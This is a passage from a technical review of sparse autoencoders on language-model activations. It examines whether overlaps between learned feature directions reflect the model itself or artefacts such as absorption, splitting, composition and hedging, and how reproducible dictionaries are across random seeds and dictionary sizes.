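A sparse, interpretable dictionary might also reflect the text rather than anything the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs found features in randomly initialised transformers. The control is to replace the model's weights with random numbers, pass the same text through the model, and train an SAE with the same settings.

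A dictionary can work well on an untrained transformer because the model gives each token a random vector, and as long as the layers don't obscure that vector, the activation still reveals which token is present. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions. The token vectors are nearly orthogonal by chance, and because only one token occupies each position, a simple readout can identify it. Both the geometric claim and the claim about number can therefore be true of an untrained model, which already has more readable features than dimensions, in nearly orthogonal directions, even if the features are as trivial as "this token is *the*". So a result on a trained model shows something about learning only if it differs from the result on an untrained one, for example because the dictionary contains features that depend on context, or because related features overlap more.

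High explained variance doesn't even require activations to be sums of features. In an online discussion, one researcher compared SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open model of width 512, with K-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. This amounts to an SAE with one active latent per input, always at a fixed strength. With about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, K-means explained between 72% and 87% of the variance, similar to simple SAEs, although better SAEs often passed 90%. The researcher had first posted higher figures, but corrected them after readers noticed that they relied on an unusual definition of explained variance. One reader repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and found that K-means explained about 87% of the variance with 3,072 clusters, while an SAE with 32 active latents explained 95%.

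Clusters couldn't do this well on evenly spread data. If activations were normally distributed with equal variance in all 512 dimensions, 16,384 clusters could explain at most about 4% of the variance, a limit that follows from information theory. The actual activations must therefore form tight groups or vary mostly in a few dimensions. The researcher also got 70% to 85% on random data but warned that the code was unchecked. Under the same limit, that result is possible only if a few dimensions dominated the random data too. The researcher didn't consider the corrected comparison evidence for or against SAEs.

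The clustering result does remove one argument for sparse features, since a method that doesn't treat activations as sums of features achieves most of the same result. The clusters also looked interpretable at a glance, often corresponding to similar contexts. But the average of a cluster isn't a feature direction. For a cluster of French legal texts, it would combine directions for French, for law and for whatever else the texts share, and would overlap with the averages of every other French cluster. If an SAE behaved partly like a clustering method, its directions would therefore overlap because typical contexts do, even if the features themselves were orthogonal. In the GPT-2 comparison, 32 latents explained more than half of what the clusters had missed, which is consistent with sums of features, but extra latents would also help with many other kinds of structure.

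### Features missing from the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAEs left between 11% and 20% of the variance unexplained. Some of this may be noise or structure not made of sparse features. But a small remainder can also contain many features, because a feature's contribution to the variance is roughly proportional to how often it appears and to the square of its strength.

In their second synthetic test, feature frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between one in 16 and one in 300,000, and the rarer half of the features carries only 0.7% of the variance. An SAE could miss all 1,600 of these rarer features and still explain 99% of the variance. Training would do little to make the SAE find them, because using a latent for a rare feature reduces the average error less than using it to improve the reconstruction of a common one.

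Strength has a similar effect. In one attention head, Makelov and colleagues found that the two names mattered about equally to the model's answer, but the vectors for the name to be predicted were slightly longer. Across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, their SAEs learned latents for many values of that name and few values of the repeated one. When the researchers subtracted part of the stronger features from the activations, the SAEs learned more of the weaker ones. A feature can therefore be missing from a dictionary even though the model relies on it.

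A dictionary is thus a biased sample of feature directions, and the bias affects some overlap statistics more than others. If each of 16,384 features has one close neighbour and a dictionary contains a random quarter of the features, the average overlap hardly changes. But only a quarter of the features in the dictionary have their close neighbour there too, so the dictionary contains only a sixteenth of the close pairs. A nearest-neighbour histogram then makes the model's features look more isolated than they are.

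The dictionary's sample of features isn't random either, because it favours frequent and strong ones. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that were always active got their own dimensions, while rarer features shared dimensions. If language models behave similarly, the features missing from the dictionary overlap more than those in it.

Missing features can also raise the measured overlaps. Suppose three features, u, a and b, are at right angles to each other, and u has no latent of its own but often appears with a and b. The decoder directions for a and b may then become a + 0.3u and b + 0.3u, which reduces the reconstruction error. After rescaling to length one, these directions overlap by 0.08, four times the typical overlap between random directions at width 2,304, even though the features don't overlap.

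We can estimate the effect of features missing from the dictionary by grouping latents by how often they fire and measuring overlaps separately in each group. If overlaps increase steadily as latents get rarer, the features too rare for the dictionary probably overlap even more. A decrease would be harder to interpret, because rare latents, like dead ones, may still point near their random starting directions.

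## Which overlaps are produced by training the dictionary?

SAEs trained on the same activations can have very different overlaps. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) compares four designs trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70. The average overlap between a decoder direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.55 for a ReLU SAE with the original sparsity penalty, 0.35 for BatchTopK, 0.15 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.11 for the paper's own design, which penalises overlap directly. Random directions would give about 0.09. The model was the same in all four cases, so the differences must come from training the dictionaries.

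Training the dictionary can produce overlaps through several known mechanisms, which small vector examples can explain. In the examples below, the model's feature directions are exactly orthogonal unless stated otherwise, so any overlap in the dictionary is an artefact of training.

### Splitting

Suppose a model represents "punctuation mark" along a direction p and adds another direction for the particular mark: c₁ for a comma, c₂ for a full stop, c₃ for a question mark. All four directions are orthogonal and have length one. The activation on a comma is then p + c₁. A small dictionary may have a single latent for all punctuation, along p. A larger one has room for a separate latent for each mark, along p + c₁, p + c₂ and p + c₃, and can rebuild any of these activations with one latent instead of two, which is an example of feature splitting. Before rescaling, any two of the new directions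 have an inner product of 1, and each has a squared length of 2, so their overlap is 0.5. If the part specific to each mark has length a instead of 1, the overlap is 1/(1 + a²), or 0.8 when a is ½.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, note that the general direction then has no latent of its own and appears only as a shared part of the specific directions. They cite Leask and others' finding that when an SAE doubles in size, only about a third of the larger dictionary's latents represent something new. The rest resemble concepts the smaller SAE already had, so larger dictionaries tend to contain more close neighbours.

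Not every split is an artefact of training the dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope dictionary with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". The model may well represent the two separately, in which case an overlap between them could come from the model itself.

The standard SAE loss doesn't directly discourage nearly identical decoder directions if the latents fire on different inputs. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call this pattern feature sharding. In their example, from a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents trained on the small open model Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The latents fired 316 and 57 times in their sample, but fired together only 7 times. Their encoder directions have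 a cosine similarity of 0.21, while their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. The formula gives 0.74 for two directions that each combine a shared part with a specific part about 0.6 as long. Adding one decoder direction to the model's activations changed the output in nearly the same way as adding the other.

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and found that close pairs are most common among the latents that contribute most. They ranked latents by their average share of the total activation and counted neighbours with an overlap above 0.7. In the median SAE, a latent in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many such neighbours as the average active latent. A plain overlap histogram therefore understates how much of a typical reconstruction involves near-duplicates.

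### Absorption, worked in numbers

Let f₁ = (1, 0) be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ = (0, 1) the direction for the word "short". Since "short" starts with S, the second feature never appears without the first. The activation is (1, 0) on other words that start with S and (1, 1) on "short".

A dictionary with the decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs two latents for "short", each at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is proportional to 2. Now replace the second decoder direction with (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71). A single latent at strength 1.41 rebuilds "short" exactly, and the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. The "starts with S" latent must stay silent on "short", which it does if its encoder direction is (1, −1): the inner product is 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short". Reconstruction is still perfect, but the decoder directions now overlap by

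(1, 0)·(0.71, 0.71) = 0.71

although the features are orthogonal. This is feature absorption. The specific latent has absorbed the general feature, and the general latent has an unexplained gap in its behaviour.

Chanin and colleagues prove that the sparsity penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. In their proof, the specific latent carries a fraction δ of the general feature, so its decoder direction lies along f₂ + δf₁ and the overlap is δ/√(1 + δ²). Reconstruction is exact for any δ from 0 to 1. The proof doesn't fix the length of the decoder directions. If the length is fixed at one, the penalty on "short" is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41. Training can therefore move toward absorption gradually. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption still frees one of its K places for another latent.

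They confirmed this with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. An SAE with four latents recovered the features exactly when they were independent. When a specific feature could appear only together with a general one, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. Absorption weakened when the relationship was less rigid. The latent values they list imply an overlap of about 0.61 when the strength of the general feature varied, and about 0.31 when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time.

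Absorption is hard to detect from activations alone, because a model with different features could produce exactly the same activations. In such a model, "short" might have the direction (0.71, 0.71) and "starts with S, but isn't *short*" the direction (1, 0). These features would overlap by 0.71 and never occur together, and the absorbed dictionary would be correct. Deciding which features a model has requires evidence about how it uses the directions.

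Chanin and colleagues found evidence of absorption in a dictionary with about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. They trained a linear classifier to find a direction for "starts with S". Switching off the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but switching it off had no significant effect if they had already removed the classifier's direction from it. So the model was using the "starts with S" direction on "short" too, as absorption predicts.

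The overlap in this case was far below 0.71, a value that requires the general and specific parts to be equally strong. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the classifier's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's value, but its activation was about five times as strong, which compensated for this. At a similarity of 0.12, the rest of the latent's direction, which presumably represents everything else about the word, is about eight times as long as its first-letter part. If the two latents share only the first-letter direction, they overlap by about 0.07, slightly less than the typical nearest-neighbour overlap for random directions in a dictionary of this size. Absorption can therefore change what a latent means without visibly changing the overlap histogram.

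### Composition

Splitting and absorption involve a general feature and its special cases. Composition merges features that are independent in meaning but occur together, such as a colour and a shape. Suppose a layer has ten dimensions and ten orthogonal features (six colours and four shapes), and every input contains one colour and one shape at equal strength. An SAE with ten latents reconstructs each input from two of them. An SAE with 24 latents can have one for each colour-shape combination, so it can reconstruct each input from a single latent.

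"Red triangle" and "red square" then overlap by 0.5, because they share one of their two equal parts. So do "red triangle" and "blue triangle". Of the 276 pairs, 96 overlap by 0.5 and the other 180 by 0. If the dictionary also has a latent for red alone, that latent overlaps by 0.71 with every red combination.

This example also matters for the claim about number. The dictionary has 24 latents in ten dimensions, all live and interpretable, and it reconstructs perfectly. Someone who counted latents would conclude that the layer stores 2.4 features per dimension, when it actually stores one feature per dimension.

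Composition doesn't always raise overlaps. In a small experiment posted online, researchers trained a toy model that stored four features in two dimensions as two opposite pairs, one on each axis. Every input contained one feature from each pair. The SAEs they trained on it mostly learned the four diagonals, each of which combines one feature from each pair. The diagonals have the same overlaps as the original feature directions, 0 and −1, so the histogram is the same for both.

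The diagonals did better even when the two strengths varied independently. If the strengths are a and b, the latent values sum to a + b with the axis directions and to √2 times the larger strength with the diagonals. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, these sums average 1 and 0.94, so the sparsity penalty is lower on average for the diagonals. Readers objected that the activations alone gave no reason to regard the original axes as the true features, which is the same ambiguity as with "short".

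### Hedging

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) use "hedging" to mean the mixing of features in an SAE with too few latents. They demonstrate it with a single latent and two orthogonal features, both of strength 1. The first feature is active on a quarter of inputs, and the second is active only on a fifth of those inputs.

Ideally, the latent would point along the first feature. But the single direction that minimises squared error is the principal axis of the table of average products,

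| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| First feature | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Second feature | 0.05 | 0.05 |

and that axis is about (0.97, 0.23). Whenever the first feature is active, there is some chance that the second is too, so it pays to include a little of it. The second part of this direction is 0.24 times the first, and the trained SAE had a ratio of about a quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the mixture makes the latent fire no more often than before.

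If the second feature is less likely when the first is active, the latent picks up a negative component of the second feature. If the two are independent, the latent contains none of the second feature, and the SAE's offset includes the missing feature at its average strength.

Hedging can therefore raise or lower overlaps. In the earlier example, hedging on a missing feature u turned a and b into a + 0.3u and b + 0.3u, which have an overlap of 0.08. If u tends to appear with a and be absent when b is present, the directions become a + 0.3u and b − 0.3u, and the overlap is −0.08. These values are small, but almost every feature is correlated with some missing one, so hedging can affect the whole dictionary. It would widen the distribution of overlaps without creating near-duplicates.

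To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues add 64 latents to a trained SAE and continue training. They then compare the old latents with those of a copy trained for the same additional time without the new latents. If an old latent had been hedging, a new latent should take over the component that belongs to another feature, so the old decoder direction should move along the new ones. They subtract the movement along 64 random directions as a baseline. On Gemma 2 2B, the effect was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536.

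Comparing a latent's encoder and decoder directions helps distinguish hedging from absorption. Hedging mixes the missing feature into both directions about equally. Absorption gives the general latent's encoder a negative component along the specific feature but leaves that feature out of its decoder. The encoder would also have this negative component if the two feature directions really overlapped, so the comparison doesn't distinguish absorption from true overlap.

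### Opposite pairs

Latent values can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to reconstruct a quantity that can be either positive or negative. Suppose a model represents a token's position in its sentence as t·u, where t runs from −1 at the start to 1 at the end. A latent along u reconstructs positions in the second half of the sentence, and a latent along −u reconstructs those in the first half. These two latents have an overlap of −1, even though the model stores a single quantity along a single direction.

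*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports opposite pairs mainly among dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. For each pair of latents, the paper multiplies the cosine similarity of the encoder directions by that of the decoder directions, then scores each latent by its highest product. A pair whose encoder directions are exactly opposite, and whose decoder directions are too, has a product of 1. Exact duplicates would also have a product of 1, but the researchers found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Latents that were active more often tended to score higher in both GPT-2 and Gemma, and with both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs.

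The researchers then tested whether these latents come from the model or from training the SAE. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents had no comparable effect. The model therefore has directions that it uses on a large share of tokens. When an SAE uses two opposite latents for one of these directions, it does so because latents can't be negative.

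Two latents can have an overlap of −1 because they represent one signed quantity or because they represent two unrelated features that share a dimension, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. How often the latents are active helps to distinguish these cases. Under the earlier formula for two opposite features, R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), features that are each present on 30% of inputs could be recovered with an R² of only 0.57. A pair of very frequent latents is therefore more likely to represent a single quantity.

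Even then, interpretation can be difficult. For one pair in layer 12, one latent seemed to follow facts about a casino in one text, while the other followed the search for a buyer. In another text, they seemed to follow healthcare and a press conference. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* suggests that such a direction may track the current topic. Whatever the direction represents, counting both latents as features overstates how many features the model stores.

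### Dictionary size and L0

Splitting, absorption and composition occur when training uses spare latents to make the code sparser, so they get worse as the dictionary grows. Hedging occurs when there are too few latents, so a larger dictionary reduces it but increases the other three. Both kinds of error may occur at once in a dictionary trained on a language model, because even a very large one probably lacks latents for many features while having several for others.

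Chanin and colleagues measured absorption with first-letter features because the correct answers are known. For each letter, they trained a classifier on the activations and identified the latents that represent the letter. They then looked for tokens that the classifier got right but on which none of those latents activated. They counted a token as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling and that latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the classifier's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the classifier got right.

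The absorption rate was higher in Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher at low L0. Absorption also occurred in SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Chanin and colleagues think their measure underestimates absorption, because it excludes cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent still fires weakly.

A low L0 encourages absorption because every latent saved can be used to reduce the error elsewhere. It also increased splitting in the first-letter tests. Hedging was somewhat worse at very low L0 in BatchTopK SAEs, though dictionary size mattered much more. These effects may all contribute to the high mean overlap that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found at very low L0.

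Raising L0 to between 200 and 300, where overlaps were lowest, isn't a complete solution. Gemma Scope's first-letter latents were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. At high L0, they fired on more of the right tokens but also more wrong ones. The dictionary with the lowest overlap therefore isn't necessarily the one whose latents track features best, though first letters are only one kind of feature and the results varied between letters.

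### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka training removes much of the incentive for absorption. Bussmann and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Their loss adds up the errors of five reconstructions of each activation, which use only the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents and then all 65,536.

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent isn't. If the general latent doesn't fire on "short", the smallest group fails to reconstruct the first-letter part of the activation, and no later latent can make up for it. Training now penalizes the general latent for not firing. Once it does fire, the specific latent no longer needs to contain the general direction, so its decoder direction can be (0, 1) instead of (0.71, 0.71).

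At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on first letters was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per letter instead of three, and explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%. Its average nearest-neighbour overlap was also substantially lower. The geometry thus changed greatly with little change in reconstruction, and at least part of the geometric change removed an artefact that an independent test had detected.

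Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee clean directions either. The smallest group is a narrow SAE, so it hedges, as Chanin and colleagues show. Suppose a general feature v always appears with one of four equally common special cases, r₁ to r₄, and each activation is v + rᵢ. The best single latent points along v + ¼(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄), which has an overlap of 0.89 with v and 0.22 with each special case. The overlap of 0.22 is much smaller than 0.71, but it is still an artefact. Relatedly, the mathematical argument about absorption in *HiPACE* (2026) needs an extra assumption to put the first latent on the general feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that the nesting doesn't guarantee that another training run finds the same features.

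### Penalties on overlap

A more direct approach is to add a penalty on overlaps to the loss. In an early trial described in an online discussion, one researcher trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the 512-dimensional output of a one-layer model. The penalty was the sum of the mean overlap, the mean nearest-neighbour overlap and the largest overlap of any pair. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, at an L0 of about 17 or 18.

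The overlaps then had two peaks, at about 0.05 and 0.3. The researcher guessed that 0.05 was the lowest value possible for 8,192 directions spread evenly over 512 dimensions. The Welch bound for this case is 0.043, so the guess is plausible. A random direction would typically have an overlap of about 0.17 with its nearest neighbour, so the latents near 0.05 were more isolated than expected by chance. The penalty explains the lower peak better than the researcher's tentative idea that the peaks reflect how the model encodes features. The peak at 0.3 remained unexplained.

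OrtSAE applies a similar penalty at a larger scale. It is a BatchTopK SAE with one more term in its loss. At each training step, the 65,536 latents fall at random into eight groups of 8,192. For every latent i, the method finds the largest overlap with another latent in the same group, squares it and averages over all latents:

penalty = average over i of (max over j ≠ i of vᵢ·vⱼ)²

The grouping keeps the computation manageable, since comparing all pairs would require computing about two billion overlaps at every step. Two latents land in the same group on about one step in eight, which is frequent enough to push close pairs apart. Increasing the number of groups from four to 64 raised the average nearest-neighbour overlap from about 0.10 to 0.20. Because the formula takes the largest signed overlap, it does not penalize pairs that point in opposite directions.

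The table gives the results of Korznikov and colleagues for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Design | Explained variance | Mean nearest-neighbour overlap | Absorption rate | Composition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.371 | 0.527 |
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.490 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.349 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.340 |

Compared with BatchTopK, the penalty cut the nearest-neighbour overlap by two thirds and the absorption rate by more than half, while lowering explained variance by 0.007. Explained variance fell by the same amount on layer 20 of Llama 3 8B, where the overlap fell from 0.327 to 0.107 and the absorption rate from 0.148 to 0.070.

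The gains are less clear for the other measures. The researchers calculate the composition rate by training a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions themselves and recording how much of their variance it explains. Directions that share parts are easier to compress, so a high score suggests composition. But nearly orthogonal directions are hard to compress whether or not they mean anything, so a penalty on overlap should lower this score almost automatically. They also report that 9% of OrtSAE's latents have no counterpart in the BatchTopK dictionary with an overlap above 0.2, while 1.5% of BatchTopK's latents have no such counterpart in OrtSAE's. The unmatched OrtSAE latents may be new features, but random directions would also be unmatched, since their closest match among 65,536 would typically have an overlap of about 0.09.

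A test that depends less on geometry checks whether deleting a few latents can remove a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier meant to recognise professions. The score rose from 0.308 to 0.322 on Gemma and from 0.103 to 0.151 on Llama. Matryoshka SAEs scored higher, with 0.385 on Gemma and 0.191 on Llama.

Overlap and absorption are related, but they have to be measured separately. OrtSAE has the lowest overlap in the table, but its absorption rate is six times that of the Matryoshka SAE. The "short" latent suggests how this can happen. It absorbed the general direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.12, and a penalty that acts mostly on close pairs has little effect on a component that small.

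### What a dictionary trained to be orthogonal can show

OrtSAE's low overlaps are not evidence for the geometric claim, because its loss rewards low overlaps whatever the model's features are like. The same is true of the SAE of Lee and colleagues. Suppose two features overlap by 0.5, so their directions are 60 degrees apart. An SAE can still make its decoder directions perfectly orthogonal in two ways. It can turn each direction outward by 15 degrees, in which case each latent fails to reconstruct sin²(15°), or about 7%, of its feature's squared length. Alternatively, it can keep one direction on the first feature, (1, 0), set the other to (0, 1), and reconstruct the second feature, (0.5, 0.87), by activating the two latents at strengths 0.5 and 0.87. This uses one more active latent but causes no error.

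The penalty could have distorted the true directions even though it lowered explained variance by only 0.007, because small distortions have little effect on reconstruction. To lower the overlap of a typical pair from 0.354 to 0.112, each direction has to turn by only about 7 degrees, which reduces what the latents reconstruct by about 1.5%. For an SAE that explains 0.843 of the variance, that is a loss of about 0.013, which is larger than the actual loss. This estimate is rough, because it ignores other neighbours and the possibility that other latents compensate, but it shows that reconstruction could have stayed this good even if the model's features had overlapped by 0.35.

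The small increase in reconstruction error shows only that a dictionary with few close neighbours can describe the activations almost as well with the same number of active latents. Accurate reconstruction at that L0 therefore doesn't require the closeness seen in the BatchTopK dictionary, and that dictionary's average nearest-neighbour overlap of 0.35 is no more a measurement of the model than the other's 0.11. If removing the close pairs had made reconstruction much worse, that would have been good evidence that the activations contain them.

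The dictionary alone is not enough to decide which description is closer to the model's own. In one encouraging example, Korznikov and colleagues could rebuild the direction of a BatchTopK latent that fires only on "Queen" almost exactly from two OrtSAE latents, one for the word itself and one for royal titles. If the model also uses the titles direction on other words, such as "King", then the BatchTopK latent had absorbed that direction and OrtSAE's penalty corrected the error. Researchers could check this as in the experiment with "short", by removing the general direction from the specific latent and seeing whether the latent's effect on the model's output disappears. The penalty might also make the opposite error and push apart directions that belong close together, as those along a circular feature may well do. Training with the penalty on artificial activations whose features overlap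 by known amounts would test for this.

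## Would another dictionary give the same directions?

If an overlap is a property of the model, another dictionary trained on the same activations should show it too. The easiest way to get one is to change only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the weights. If two latents overlap by 0.5 in one run and their counterparts in the next run are orthogonal, at least one of those values is a result of the dictionary's training rather than a property of the model.

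Training with a new seed also reveals directions that have barely moved from their random starting points. In the nearly frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, a decoder direction could be 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is its random starting direction and u is the part it learned. Two runs that learned the same u from different seeds would have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.36. With the same seed, they would also share r, and the similarity would be 1. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed. Agreement between Gemma Scope dictionaries may therefore come partly from their shared initialization.

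### Matching one dictionary to another

Latents have no natural order, so we first have to decide which latent in dictionary B corresponds to which in dictionary A. The simpler rule gives each latent in A its best match, the direction in B with the highest cosine similarity. The stricter rule pairs the latents one to one. Among all possible pairings π, it picks the one with the highest average similarity,

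(1/n) Σᵢ vᵢᴬ·vᴮ_π(i)

which the Hungarian algorithm finds without trying every pairing. The result doesn't always give a latent its nearest neighbour. If one latent has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to two candidates and another has 0.8 and 0.1 to the same two, the algorithm takes the two pairs at 0.8, because their average beats that of 0.9 and 0.1.

Best matching can count one latent twice. Suppose A contains (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), while B contains (0.95, 0.32, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Both latents in A have a similarity of 0.95 to B's first latent and 0 to its second. Best matching pairs both with the first and reports complete agreement. One-to-one matching has to give one of them the second latent, at a similarity of 0, and reports that half the latents agree. (Best matching from B to A would also have reported half, so the simpler rule depends on which dictionary comes first.)

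The choice of rule seems to make little difference for whole dictionaries, because Paulo and Belrose found nearly the same share of matched latents with either. But the two rules give different results in the example, where A has a pair of latents with an overlap of 0.8 and B has a single latent in their place. Double counting affects close pairs like this one, which matter most when testing the geometry.

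### How often latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one block of neurons in Pythia-160M. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed. They matched the latents of two runs one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

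Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Unmatched latents can still have clear meanings. In a comparison of two of the runs, one unmatched latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, it counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but few latents were near the average. About half reappeared in at least 95% of the dictionaries, and a tenth in at most 5%. These shares depended on the type of SAE.

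| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Reappear in at least 95% of runs | Reappear in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |

Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Both studies found less agreement when more latents could be active at once, which fits the earlier finding that a looser limit leaves room for more solutions. Both also found ReLU SAEs more reproducible than TopK SAEs, but a study by Song and colleagues found the reverse. Differences in the number of dead latents may explain part of the conflict.

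The 75% and the 42% aren't directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues required only a similar decoder direction, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to match and used larger dictionaries.

The unstable latents matter less to the reconstruction. In the GPT-2 dictionaries they fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off groups of latents, reconstruction and next-token prediction worsened much less for unstable latents than for stable ones, even though they switched off four times as many unstable latents to make up for their rarity. The automatic descriptions of unstable latents mostly concerned spelling, such as words that start with "Tro".

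Whether SAEs reproduce their latents across seeds depends on the activations they are trained on. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Many latents still got high interpretability scores, so comparing seeds revealed a failure that those scores missed.

### Why agreement is not enough

Two dictionaries trained with the same loss can make the same mistake. In the earlier absorption example, pointing a latent for "short" along (0.71, 0.71) instead of (0, 1) lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the seed. Both dictionaries would then show an overlap of 0.71 between features that are orthogonal in the model.

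The ReLU SAE, the most reproducible design in the table, also seems to be one of the most prone to artefacts. In the OrtSAE experiments on Gemma 2 2B, it had the most absorption and the closest neighbours of the four designs. This comparison spans different models and settings, so it's only suggestive. But there is no reason to expect the sparsity penalty to favour the model's own directions just because it leads different runs to similar ones.

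Dictionaries can also agree because they started out the same. Archetypal SAEs build every decoder direction as a weighted average of fixed reference points, and their inventors reported unusually stable dictionaries. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) points out that the reference points came from the same clustering of the data in every run. The dictionaries were therefore identical before training, and their agreement afterward showed only that they had not diverged. Brzozowski and Chung repeated the test on Pythia-160M with different starting points. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a latent to its nearest counterpart (one minus the cosine similarity) was about 0.35 for the archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

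They recommend measuring this distance throughout training. If it starts high and falls, separate runs are converging. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports such curves for an SAE whose encoder and decoder directions have to stay aligned. Runs of this SAE agreed with each other more closely than runs of a standard TopK SAE did throughout training. But they may agree because the alignment constraint favours the same wrong directions in every run.

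A shared offset can inflate agreement too. Activations often have a large mean, and if it isn't subtracted, the learned directions all lean towards it. Among the cluster centres that Brzozowski and Chung computed for Pythia-160M, the average cosine similarity was 0.36 before they subtracted the mean and 0.002 afterwards. Such an offset raises similarity both between dictionaries and within each one, so both dictionaries would support the same wrong conclusion about the model.

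### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even if dictionaries trained from different seeds agreed perfectly, their directions could still depend on dictionary size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether SAEs find a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). They trained eight ReLU SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and compared sizes by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one.

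If adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary was missing something. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary probably represented the same thing already, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. The effect depended largely on the latent's highest cosine similarity with the latents in the smaller dictionary. Adding a latent usually helped when this similarity was below about 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 fell below this level when compared with the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 reduced the smallest SAE's error by almost 10%, so its dictionary was incomplete.

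To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the dictionary with 49,152 latents. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, used about four of them to rebuild each direction, and explained 55% of the variance. Four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of another random direction, although fitting them to the data would raise that figure. The direction for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and a few others.

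Shared parts like these would raise overlaps across the whole dictionary. If four orthogonal parts contribute equally to the explained 55%, each accounts for about 0.14 of a direction's squared length, so two latents that share one part overlap by about 0.14. Each part appears in about 85 latents, so a typical latent would overlap by roughly that much with about 340 others. In a set of random directions the same size as the dictionary, the 340th-nearest neighbour would overlap by only 0.09. Composition, like a low effective dimension, may therefore help explain why overlaps in GPT-2 dictionaries are high even for distant neighbours.

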